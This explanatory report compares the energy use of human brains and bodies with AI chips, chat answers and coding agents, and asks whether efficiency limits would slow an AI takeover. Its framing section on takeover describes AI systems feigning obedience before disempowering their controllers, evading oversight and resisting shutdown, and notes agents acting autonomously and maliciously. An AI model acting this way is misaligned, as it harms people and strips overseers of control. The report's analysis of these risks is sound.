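# Energy efficiency of people and machines, and what it means for AI takeover

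## What is being compared, and why might it matter?

A human body runs on about 100 watts, roughly the power of an old filament light bulb, and gets that energy from food. The brain uses about 20 of those watts. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots and the software agents that carry out longer tasks, run on electricity, and a single chip running them can draw seven times as much power as a whole person. Robots also run on electricity, mostly from batteries.

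Writers disagree about whether this difference in energy efficiency would hold back an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against people's will. Some argue that the brain uses so little energy that it must already be near the limits of physics, which would leave machines little room to improve on it. Others expect human workers to stay in demand because they use so little energy, and still others think electricity costs too little for any of this to matter. Much of the disagreement comes from what each writer counts, so the definitions need care.

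### Energy, power and efficiency

Energy is the capacity to do work or to heat something. Its standard unit is the joule, and lifting a small apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A 10-watt bulb left on for five minutes (300 seconds) uses 3,000 joules. A watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules, and electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is 1,000 watt-hours. Food labels use the kilocalorie, which is 4,184 joules, so someone who eats about 2,070 kilocalories a day uses an average of 100 watts.

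People often quote power when they mean energy. A chip's 700 watts is the rate at which it uses energy, and the total energy a job takes also depends on how long the job runs. A 700-watt chip that finished a task in one second would use 700 joules, while a 20-watt brain that needed a minute for the same task would use 1,200.

Efficiency is useful output per joule. An LED bulb gives about as much light from 9 watts as a filament bulb gives from 60, so it is more than six times as efficient as a lamp. But the filament bulb would work well as a heater for a small room, so its efficiency depends on which output counts as useful. For a chip, that might be arithmetic operations or finished paragraphs; for a leg or a motor, it might be distance covered or weight lifted. A machine can rank high on one of these measures and far lower on another.

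Comparisons in this field often involve factors of hundreds or thousands, and writers express them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. A walker covers about 5 kilometres an hour and a car in town about 50, one order of magnitude more. Uncertainties can also span an order of magnitude. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, puts the number of synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) in a human brain between 0.1 and 1 quadrillion, and any figure computed from that number has the same tenfold uncertainty.

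### Where to draw the boundary

The system boundary determines which energy an estimate includes. An estimate of the energy used in a car journey might include only the petrol in the tank, or also the energy used to refine the petrol and make the car's steel. These estimates can differ a great deal and still all be correct.

For a person, the narrowest boundary is the brain. According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, an adult brain weighs about 1,350 grams, or 2% of the body's mass, and needs some 400 kilocalories a day (about 20 watts), or 20 to 25% of the body's energy intake. Oxygen use gives a rough check. *Synapses*, a 2022 review of the brain's energy use, reports that a resting adult consumes 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, of which the brain takes about 49. The body releases roughly 20 kilojoules per litre of oxygen, so these rates correspond to about 84 watts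 for the body and 16 for the brain (own calculation). The usual figures of 100 and 20 watts are rounded, and the 100 allows for some movement.

A brain needs a heart, lungs and gut to work, so a thinking person uses at least the body's 100 watts. People also heat houses, drive, and buy things made in factories, which all take energy. Primary energy covers all of this, counting fuel and other sources as they enter the economy, before power stations lose part of the energy as heat. *How much energy does a person use in a year?* (2024), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), puts US consumption in 2023 at about 279 million British thermal units (Btu) per person, an average of 9.3 kilowatts (own calculation, at 1,055 joules to the Btu). EIA's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026) gives a national total of 96 quadrillion Btu for 2025, which works out at 9.4 kilowatts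 each for about 342 million residents.

That number is an average over the whole economy, so it includes a lot of energy that residents don't use directly. In 2022, Alaska used about 987 million Btu per person and Rhode Island 171 million, a gap that has more to do with industry and climate than with how Alaskans think or work. The world average was about 75 million Btu, or 2.5 kilowatts. The total excludes the energy in food but includes the diesel that farms burn to grow it.

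Carlos Baquero's *The Energy Footprint of Humans and Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, shows how much the answer can depend on which energy is counted. It considers a writer who produces 250 words an hour. Counting only food, the hour takes about 0.12 kWh. Dividing an American's annual share of electricity, about 12,500 kWh, by 2,080 working hours instead gives around 6 kWh. The same division applied to the article's figure for all US energy, close to 80,000 kWh per person a year, gives 38 kWh, while the brain alone uses about 0.02 kWh (own calculations). The largest of these figures is about 1,900 times the smallest.

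The right boundary depends on the question. For the physics of computing, the brain alone is a sensible unit. For whether handing a task to a machine saves energy, only the energy use that would change matters. Heating the writer's house doesn't count, because the house needs heating either way. The wide boundary suits questions about what a society must supply to keep people alive and able to work, which is closer to what matters if people and machines ever compete for the same energy.

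A machine's power use also depends on what is counted. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI data centres use, has a rated power of 700 watts, and the server node that holds it draws about 1.5 kilowatts at full load, according to *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025). Data centres also contain cooling and power equipment, and less than half of an AI data centre's power reaches the chips, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. On that basis, a data centre draws more than 1.4 kilowatts for each 700-watt chip.

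Developing an AI system also takes energy, including for training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Ostrovsky compares the final training run of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, to powering a town of 4,000 Americans for a year. That is about 320 million kWh if the comparison covers all their energy, or about 50 million if it covers only electricity (own calculation from Baquero's per-person figures). At the three developers for which Epoch AI has estimates, final runs took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development, and experiments and abandoned models took much of the rest. Making the chips and buildings also takes energy, which many estimates, including Baquero's, leave out.

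Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set off a public argument about this comparison in February 2026. Asked in New Delhi about the electricity that training consumes, he replied that it "also takes a lot of energy to train a human", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, he meant some 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time, and industry leaders and sustainability advocates objected. The table below applies his comparison to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose training took an estimated 1,287,000 kWh of electricity. The calculations are this report's own and assume a steady 100 watts of food and Baquero's figures for US consumption.

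| Energy counted for the person | Total over 20 years | People per GPT-3 training run |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 17,500 kWh | about 73 |
| Share of US electricity | 250,000 kWh | about 5 |
| Share of all US energy | 1.6 million kWh | about 0.8 |

The bottom row slightly favors the machine because it compares electricity with fuel. A power station that burns gas or coal uses two to three kilowatt-hours of fuel for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it delivers, and allowing for that raises 0.8 to about 2. So Altman had a point if one counts all the energy an American uses, but hardly any if one counts only food, which is what he mentioned. Grok 4 fits his claim less well, since its final training run alone used as much energy as 4,000 people use in one year, or 200 people in twenty. Raising a child for twenty years produces one adult, but, as Baquero notes, anyone who holds a trained model can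 copy it, which spreads the energy used in training over all the copies.

### Efficiency and capacity

Capacity is total output, and efficiency is only one of its two ingredients:

output per second = (output per joule) × (joules per second)

A less efficient system can therefore produce more than a more efficient one if it has enough power. An airliner uses far more energy than a bird, but it can carry hundreds of people across the Pacific, which no number of birds could do. Olin-Ammentorp makes this comparison, but also points out that carrier pigeons delivered single small parcels for centuries, and that aircraft could not take over the job until drones arrived.

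Suppose a machine needed 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power, to do the work of one good engineer. It would be far less efficient than a brain, but many such machines could still run. Ostrovsky describes a Meta data centre whose first phase, due early in 2028, will have 1.7 gigawatts (a gigawatt is a billion watts), enough to run 85,000 of them day and night (own calculation). All human brains together draw about 160 gigawatts, at 20 watts each for some 8.2 billion people, while AI computing already used tens of gigawatts by mid-2026. Brains account for less than 1% of humanity's energy use, which averages 2.5 kilowatts a person.

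Energy efficiency directly determines how much a person or machine can do only when the energy budget is fixed, as it is for a robot running on a battery or a hiker carrying a rucksack of food. A data centre with a grid connection and money can usually buy more energy, so lower efficiency instead raises its energy bill, which may be large or small compared with the price of its chips. Most of the arguments below depend on whether an expanding AI would have a fixed energy budget, and how large that budget would be.

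### What counts as a takeover

People often picture an AI takeover as something like a coup, in which AI systems with their own goals outmatch the people in charge of them and seize power, perhaps after pretending to be obedient for a time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how such systems may prefer a world they fully control and choose to disempower the humans trying to control them.

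A takeover could also happen slowly, without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people to work and take part. As AI replaces that participation, they argue, people would lose influence until they became "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Similarly, the owners of a family firm might hand one decision after another to a capable manager until they can neither run the business nor dismiss him. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and contrasts them with the older tradition of sudden takeover scenarios associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others.

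Loss of control is a wider term that covers any case in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is costly, according to a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. One runaway program on a few rented servers would qualify, even though it would be far from deciding humanity's future. Experts judged in the report that the systems of the time could not cause humanity as a whole to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some recent AI agents have acted autonomously and maliciously.

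In a sudden takeover, energy affects how quickly a hostile system could gain computing power and machinery. In a gradual one, the efficiency of AI systems can itself cause the harm. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if AI systems use land, energy and raw materials more efficiently than people do, markets will tend to move those resources away from human uses.

### Three positions

One position holds that physical limits would slow or cap an AI's expansion. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) argued that the brain already computes about as efficiently as conventional hardware can, so an AI redesigning itself would have little left to gain. He did not think AI was safe, but he expected that if people lost out, it would be through slow economic competition.

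A separate claim is that people's energy efficiency would keep them useful, and so give them some lasting bargaining power. Cannell holds this view too, and expects people to stay in the economy as "highly efficient general purpose robots" after AI has taken most of the better-paid intellectual work. The best-known related economic argument is in the blogger Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Smith argued that people might keep good jobs even alongside superior machines because of comparative advantage, the principle that a producer who is worse at everything can still be worth hiring. His argument requires some limit that applies to AI and not to people, and when he reposted the essay in 2026 he warned that energy is not such a limit, since both need it.

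Both views face the objection that energy is too cheap and plentiful for people's energy efficiency to matter much. The researcher Carl Shulman argues this at length in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, starting from the observation that the 20 watts a brain uses cost a fraction of a cent an hour. He does accept a physical limit, set by how fast the Earth can radiate waste heat into space, but considers it distant. Ostrovsky makes the narrower point that power currently costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay to run them.

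## How do brains and AI chips compare per operation?

One way to compare a brain with a chip is to divide the number of elementary steps each performs per second by the power it uses. For a chip, the steps are arithmetic operations, and the manufacturer publishes the count. For a brain, researchers usually count synaptic operations, each of which is one signal passing through one synapse. Nobody can measure the brain's count directly, and estimates depend heavily on how much energy a signal uses.

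### The brain's energy budget

Brain cells run on adenosine triphosphate (ATP), which they make using glucose and oxygen. Each ATP molecule releases about 10⁻¹⁹ joules when a cell breaks it down. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) puts the length of the fine blood vessels that supply the brain at about 400 miles.

A neuron uses much of its ATP to pump ions (charged atoms) across its outer membrane. The pumps maintain a voltage of 60 to 70 millivolts across it, called the resting potential. Ions keep leaking back, so the pumps must run even when the cell is not signalling. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief reversal of the voltage that travels down its output fibre, the axon, to its synapses. There the spike can trigger the release of a chemical transmitter, which opens channels in the next neuron and lets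 ions flow in. The pumps must then restore the ion balance in both neurons, and cells must recycle the transmitter.

Researchers drew up an early energy budget for these processes in rat cortex, the brain's outer layer, assuming that each neuron fires four times a second. *Synapses* reports that they assigned 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to the currents in receiving neurons, 13% to resting potentials and 6% to transmitter recycling and calcium flows. These shares add up to 100% without general upkeep, so they cover only the energy used for signalling. They also depend on the assumed firing rate, since maintaining resting potentials takes the same energy at any rate.

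In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) adapted the rat figures to the larger neurons of the human cortex and got a very different energy budget. Maintaining resting potentials takes 38% of the energy, with 28% used in neurons and 10% in glia, the brain's supporting cells. Pumping ions back after spikes takes only 13%. Nearly half goes to functions other than signalling, such as transporting materials along axons.

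Lennie then worked out how often neurons can afford to fire:

1. Brain scans that measure glucose use imply that the cortex consumes about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute.
2. Blocking the ion pumps with a drug cuts energy use by about half, so pumping takes about 1.7 × 10²¹.
3. Resting potentials need 1.3 × 10²¹ of that, which leaves roughly 0.4 × 10²¹ for spikes.
4. Restoring the ions after one spike takes 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP, and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons. The remaining energy therefore allows 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or one every six seconds.

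Assumptions that all tend to lower the estimated energy per spike raise the cap on the average firing rate to 0.94 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Individual neurons in monkeys can fire up to 100 times a second during a task, so most of the others must be nearly silent at any moment. Lennie estimates that only about one in 312 cortical neurons can fire strongly (50 times a second) at the same time.

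Later measurements have changed parts of this budget. According to the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, spikes let in only about 25% more sodium than the theoretical minimum, so older budgets overestimated the energy spikes use. Those budgets may also have underestimated the energy used to recycle the vesicles that hold neurotransmitter. These corrections don't raise Lennie's cap by much. He attributed 52% of a spike's energy use to the currents it causes in receiving neurons and about 39% to its passage along the axon and through the cell. Even if that passage used no energy, the cap would rise only from 0.16 to about 0.27 spikes a second (own calculation).

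William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy differently, into computation (processing incoming signals within a neuron) and communication (spikes and other energy used to send signals). In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), they estimated that computation in the cortex takes 0.2 watts and long-distance communication more than 20 times as much. In the version published in PNAS in 2021, they lowered computation to 0.1 watts and put communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. On those figures, computation in the cortex accounts for about half a percent of the brain's 20 watts. The exact ratio of communication to computation depends on where they drew the line between the two, but moving signals clearly takes much more of the brain's energy than combining them.

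### Energy per synaptic operation

Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's estimated number of synaptic operations per second by its power. A neuron fires 0.7 times a second on average, and each spike reaches all the synapses on its axon. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that makes

0.7 × 10¹⁴ = 7 × 10¹³ synaptic operations per second,

and dividing by 20 watts gives 3.5 × 10¹², or 3.5 trillion, per joule. With 10¹⁵ synapses, the upper estimate, the answer is 35 trillion. One synaptic operation then costs between 29 and 290 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules).

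The firing rate matters as much as the number of synapses. If the whole brain fired at Lennie's 0.16 spikes a second, the range would drop to 0.8 to 8 trillion operations per joule (own calculation).

The energy use of a single synapse provides a partial check on Olin-Ammentorp's range. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that a synapse in the primate cortex uses 5,000 to 9,000 glucose molecules a second. Each molecule holds about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so at 0.7 spikes a second a synapse performs 17 to 30 trillion operations per joule (own calculation), which is towards the top of the range.

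All these figures are averages that include the energy used for resting potentials and upkeep. The extra energy for one more spike is much smaller. Lennie's 2.4 billion ATP per spike, divided among the 17,500 synapses he assumed per neuron, comes to about 14 femtojoules per synapse, or some 70 trillion operations per joule (own calculation). Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) cites a similar figure of 10 femtojoules from the physicist Karlheinz Meier. A brain can't switch off its resting potentials, though, so the average is the better figure to compare with a chip's total power.

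### Where a chip's energy goes

Like the brain, a chip uses far more energy to move information than to combine it. According to figures from the engineer Bill Dally, cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much.

Chip designers therefore try to make chips use each number they fetch many times. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory and much smaller, faster stores next to the arithmetic circuits. Nvidia lists the main memory's speed as 3.35 terabytes a second, which is about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers. The chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, it has to use each number it fetches in almost 600 operations on average (own calculation).

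A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read most or all of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the chip is answering only one person, it uses each weight it fetches for just one multiplication and one addition, so it spends most of its energy and time on fetching weights.

Batching gets around this by handling many people's requests together. The chip fetches a weight once and applies it to all of them. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token at a batch size of *b* with a simple formula:

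E(b) ≈ (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

Here *k* is the energy for loading the weights, which doesn't depend on the number of requests, and *m* is the energy that each extra request adds. Suppose *k* were 20 joules and *m* were 1 joule. Each token would take 21 joules for a single request, 3 joules in a batch of ten and 1.2 joules in a batch of a hundred. Even larger batches would save very little more energy, and each user would wait longer for the next token.

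A brain stores its weights in the synapses that use them, so it doesn't need to fetch them from memory or process requests in batches. Olin-Ammentorp argues that this difference matters more than the energy per operation, because a robot or phone that serves one user can't spread the energy of loading weights across many users.

Chips also use power without doing useful work. Transistors leak current, clock signals keep switching and memory needs refreshing, even when few requests arrive. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, reports that Google makes separate chips for training and for running models partly because circuits a job doesn't use still take up some of the power budget.

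Cooling and power conversion take another share of the electricity. Nvidia, which sells equipment meant to reduce these losses, says in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* that they can leave only about 60% of a site's electricity for useful work. That is higher than Ostrovsky's estimate of under half.

### Operations per joule

A chip's operations per joule depend on its numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. A multiplier for 8-bit numbers needs much less circuitry than one for 16-bit numbers, and AI models usually still work well with the extra rounding.

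Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but this assumes that half the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. Without that assumption, the chip performs 989 trillion a second. At 700 watts, that is 1.4 trillion operations per joule, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, came into full production in 2026. Nvidia lists its speed when it doesn't skip zeros as 4 quadrillion 16-bit, 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit or 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, Rubin's power rating rose from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts before release. The table shows each chip's speed divided by its rated power (own calculations).

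| Precision | H100, trillion operations per joule | Rubin, trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 8-bit | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 4-bit | – | 15 |

Most of Rubin's efficiency gain over the H100 comes from using shorter numbers. At 16 bits, Rubin is only about a fifth more efficient, and at 32 bits it is less efficient. Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, also uses 4-bit arithmetic. ServeTheHome reports that a cluster of 9,600 of these chips performs 121 quintillion operations a second, with about twice the performance per watt of Google's previous generation.

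Nvidia also publishes figures for a whole 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, which work out to 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. That looks too high, because at 2.3 kilowatts each, the chips alone would draw 92 megawatts, leaving only 8 megawatts for the other computers, the network and the cooling. The chips would probably have to run below their rated power, and then they might not reach their peak speed. If half of a site's power reached the chips, the figure would be closer to 8 trillion.

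The H100 at 8 bits falls just short of the bottom of Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain, 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey he used also fell below the range, and he expected the gap to shrink and perhaps disappear over the next decade. Rubin is already inside the range at both 8 and 4 bits. At full speed, one Rubin chip uses 115 times as much power as a brain and performs 50 to 500 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the brain performs synaptic operations (own calculation).

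### Why the match is weak

The chip figures are peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach because the arithmetic circuits spend part of their time waiting for data. The brain figures are averages over ordinary life, so the comparison favors the chip.

It is also unclear how many arithmetic operations one synaptic operation equals. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so in a simple model it adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is one operation. In an artificial network, the chip performs two operations, multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a running total. If a synaptic operation corresponds to both, the chips' figures should be halved, and Rubin's figure at 4 bits drops from 15 trillion to about 8 trillion.

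Real synapses behave less predictably than either model suggests. A spike often fails to release any transmitter (Lennie assumed half the time), and the response depends on recent activity and on the chemicals around the synapse. Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, combine signals in ways that a simple sum can't capture. Each synaptic operation does more than a multiplication if this extra behaviour matters for thinking, but it may do less if most of the behaviour is noise or a side effect of computing with living cells.

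A synapse also stores information. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse, which gives the whole brain between 59 and 590 terabytes. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding that much would take 200 to 2,000 chips with a combined power rating of 0.5 to 4.7 megawatts (own calculation), even though a single chip matches dozens of brains in operations. Nobody knows how much of the brain's storage capacity its skills require, and current AI models do a great deal with far less storage.

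Finally, synapses change as people use them, so the brain's 20 watts cover learning as well as thinking. A chip running a finished model normally doesn't change the model's weights. Changing them requires separate training, which uses more energy, though one training run serves every copy of the model.

### How much computing does a brain do?

All this makes it risky to multiply the brain's synaptic operations per second by a chip's energy per operation and treat the result as the power a machine needs to think. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt to find a better number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, the usual measure of a computer's speed) would be enough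 to do any mental task a person can, given the right software. He considered four methods of estimating this.

- **Mechanistic.** This method adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's signalling. Carlsmith took 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, relying partly on Lennie, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second. Allowing between one and about a hundred FLOP for each, he reached 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
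- **Functional.** Here the starting point is a program that already does the job of some part of the brain. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second, roughly as fast as people can recognise them. Scaling that up to a whole brain means guessing what share of the visual system does the same job, and how much better human vision is. Carlsmith described his own guesses as "very made-up", but took the result as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.
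- **Limit.** Physics sets a least amount of heat for erasing a bit of information, the Landauer limit, so 20 watts allow only about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. A computer limited to 20 watts and using present designs for multipliers could therefore do at most about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This isn't a strict bound on the brain's computing, because the brain may work in ways that erase far fewer bits than ordinary arithmetic.
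- **Communication.** Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly. The research group AI Impacts estimated how fast signals travel between the brain's neurons and compared it with the ratio of communication to arithmetic in existing computers, which gave about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He said these figures were not estimates of the brain's own speed in FLOP/s, or of the minimum needed to match it. He compared the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only example is made of steel. One can find a number of bricks that would surely be enough, but no number is the true equivalent of the steel bridge.

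His range spans many orders of magnitude, and the energy estimates built on it vary just as much. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the brain's storage and processing ability would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of the power humanity uses. He put the brain at 10 watts, a trillion times less, and concluded that computers would need 40 doublings of efficiency to match it, which would take about 120 years.

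Sandberg worked backwards from the 10 terawatts to see what Krauss must have assumed. Computers in use at the time needed about 25 nanojoules per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would run 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Only one published estimate of the brain's computing comes close to that, and it counts individual protein molecules as computing elements. Sandberg also noted that a single graphics chip could already transcribe speech fairly well, which would be surprising if it had only a hundred-billionth of a brain's computing power. He wrote that assuming a number of operations and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want".

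The same calculation for H100 chips, at 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, shows how much the assumption matters. The power figures cover only the chips, running at peak speed (own calculations).

| Operations per second assumed for a brain | Power on H100 chips |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range) | 7 watts |
| 10¹⁵ (his "more likely than not" figure) | 700 watts |
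| 10¹⁷ (top of his mechanistic range) | 70 kilowatts |
| 4 × 10²⁰ (implied by Krauss) | 280 megawatts |
| 10²¹ (his under-10% threshold) | 700 megawatts |

Specialised AI chips are about 35,000 times more efficient than the average computer of 2015, which reduces Krauss's estimate of 10 terawatts by the same factor if his operation count is kept. But changing the assumed count changes the answer even more. With the same chips, the estimates in the table range from less power than a brain uses to the output of a large power station.

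Sandberg's deeper objection is that a machine may not need to copy the brain's operations. Even simulations of neurons vary in detail. The detailed, standard Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity, while a simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and still reproduces much of the behaviour. An AI that works with ideas at a higher level could skip the individual spikes. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer takes microseconds because it doesn't have to route each comparison through billions of neurons. In Sandberg's view, the brain is evidence only that some system can think on 20 watts, and other systems could do the same work with far more energy or far less.

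## How do people and AI compare on the same mental task?

Another way to compare a brain with a machine is to give both the same task and measure the energy each uses. This avoids having to guess how many operations a brain performs. But the two results have to be about equally good, and someone still has to decide how much of the person's energy to count.

### Words and chat answers

Olin-Ammentorp compares the energy that people and language models use per word. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so each word takes 0.3 seconds, and in that time a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules. He used public measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's data-centre chips and counted two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than the brain.

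Some of Olin-Ammentorp's choices favor the machines and some favor the brain. The models are this efficient only when a chip answers many requests in one batch. He also counts the energy a talking brain uses to see, hear and keep the body upright, because the brain can't switch those functions off. But his comparison uses talking, which is one of the fastest ways people produce words. In Baquero's example, a person writing 250 words an hour uses 288 joules of brain energy per word, while the language model needs about 5 (own calculation).

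Most published figures are for a whole chat answer. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from Google's own data centres. The median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh, 33 times less than a year earlier. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft) gives a modelled median of 0.31 Wh for large AI services, with half of the estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 Wh, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. An often-repeated 2023 estimate was about 3 Wh, but Oviedo and colleagues think that high-profile figures of this kind overstate the energy by 4 to 20 times because they assume inefficient equipment.

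Published estimates of AI energy use agree better when they cover the same equipment. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 estimates and converted them all to cover the servers plus their cooling and power equipment. Five independent estimates for ordinary chat services then fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. His reference value for a short answer, 0.34 Wh, is the energy a brain uses in about a minute, or a whole body in 12 seconds (own calculation). Such an answer is a few hundred words long and would take Baquero's writer about an hour. For short pieces of text, the machine therefore uses less energy than a person's brain alone.

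Many requests take much more energy than the typical one. Models that reason at length before answering write thousands of tokens that the user may never see, and Bahi puts a reasoning answer at 4.7 Wh, about 14 minutes of brain energy. That value could be far off, because the estimates behind it range from 1.1 to 34 Wh and nine of the ten come from a single modelling study. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests took about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying the energy of a typical request by the number of prompts would miss 70 to 93% of the total. Even so, they estimate that AI use at a university with 20,000 students in 2026 takes 17.3 MWh a year, an average of 2 kilowatts, which is about the power of 20 human bodies.

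### Long tasks and rereading

An AI agent works in a loop. It reads files, runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next, and each step is a separate request to the model. Software developers use agents for hours at a time, and two have estimated the energy this uses from their own records.

In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) made what he called a "napkin math" estimate of his own use. He started from an Epoch AI estimate that a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes about 40 Wh, and assumed that energy per token is proportional to the prices Anthropic charges for its Claude models. That gave him 1,950 Wh per million tokens the model writes, 390 per million it newly reads and 39 per million it rereads. His median session made 24 requests, processed 592,000 tokens and used an estimated 41 Wh. On a median working day, with two or three agents running at once, he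 used an estimated 1,300 Wh.

Zeke Hausfather got a much higher estimate in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Over eight weeks in mid-2026, he typed 1,138 prompts into Anthropic's coding agent, which led to more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion tokens. He applied three published sets of energy factors, including Couch's, to the token counts and estimated that this used between 70 and 330 kWh, with a best estimate of 170 kWh. His median session used about 600 Wh, with a range of 250 to 1,200 Wh.

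The two estimates differ mostly because Hausfather's median session processed around ten million tokens, 17 times as many as Couch's. Both come to between 60 and 70 Wh per million tokens (own calculation). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both men inferred the energy used for rereading from prices. Anthropic publishes no energy figures, and Bahi calls the agent estimates the least certain in his database.

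Rereading matters so much because a language model keeps no memory from one request to the next. At every step, the software around it sends it the whole record so far: the instructions, the files opened, the commands run and their results. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, about what Couch's agent loaded before he typed anything, and each step adds 1,000. Over 100 steps the record grows to about 120,000 tokens, but the model processes almost 7 million, 98% of which it has already read (own calculation). Doubling the number of steps would more than triple the total. In Hausfather's records, 96% of the tokens were rereading and only 0.4% were text the model wrote.

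A reread token takes less energy than a new one because the provider stores the results of the first reading, and the chip loads them instead of working them out again. With Couch's factors, the rereading in this example takes about 270 Wh and the first reading about 60 Wh. Only the AI companies know how much energy rereading really takes, but Hausfather's cases range from 1% to 25% of the energy of new reading, which would add between about 27 and 670 Wh here.

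*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy used by AI chips, processors and memory, instead of estimating it, while agents worked on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing accounts or designing parts. The strongest of the five models compared, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, used an average of 0.43 megajoules (119 Wh) per task. Cooling would add somewhat to that. This is close to the 150 Wh that Hausfather estimated for one prompt to his agent.

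### One job, three boundaries

This comparison assumes that one agent session can do a job as well as a person who needs seven hours for it. In that time, the person's brain uses 140 Wh and their whole body uses 700 Wh. An average American's share of all US energy use, at 9.3 kilowatts, comes to about 65 kWh over the same seven hours. The table shows whether the person or the AI uses less energy if the session takes Couch's 41 Wh, Hausfather's 600 Wh or the top of Hausfather's range (own calculations).

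| Energy counted for the person | Seven hours | Against 41 Wh | Against 600 Wh | Against 1,200 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 140 Wh | AI uses less | Person uses less | Person uses less |
| Body | 700 Wh | AI uses less | AI uses less | Person uses less |
| Share of US energy | 65 kWh | AI uses less | AI uses less | AI uses less |

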